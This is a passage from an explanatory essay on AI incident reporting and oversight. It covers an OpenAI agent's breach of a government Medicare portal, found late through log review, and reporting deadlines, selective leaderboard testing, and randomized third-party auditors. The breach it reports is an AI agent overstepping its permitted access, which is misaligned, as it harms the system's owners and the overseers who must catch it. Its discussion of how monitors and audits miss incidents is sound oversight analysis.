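| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. This is good evidence for full logging, because the agency had apparently noticed nothing. But the logs had existed for weeks before anyone found the breach in them.

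The next 29 days were a delay in reporting, not in measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. We need not assume that it meant to hide anything, since it did eventually report the incident, and a cautious company may honestly prefer to wait until it has the facts. The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about it only nine days later.

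A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because such deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident. A company that searches its logs less thoroughly will learn of fewer incidents and report fewer, so a regulator who treats a low number of reports as a sign of safety would reward companies for searching less.

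The definition of an incident also matters. As signed in 2025, SB 53 mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows such a risk has grown. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

### Choosing which results to publish

A company can also mislead people with accurate figures. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site let companies test several versions of a model and publish only the results they liked. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed some of the findings.

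The advantage from this can be large. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each measured rating about 10 points up or down. The highest-scoring version will be rated about 20 points above its true level on average. The published rating is too high even though every vote is genuine. A more accurate leaderboard would reduce the error, and requiring companies to publish every test would remove most of the advantage.

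The Illinois law could be much stronger than a duty to report, because an independent auditor could look for unpublished tests and unreported incidents. A lot depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

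Measuring the gas in a chimney is much simpler than judging whether an AI company is safe. Auditors would need their own AI overseers to search billions of runs, and those might miss the same problems as the company's overseers. The auditors would also need access to the original logs, because a company that chose which logs to hand over could leave out the runs that mattered.
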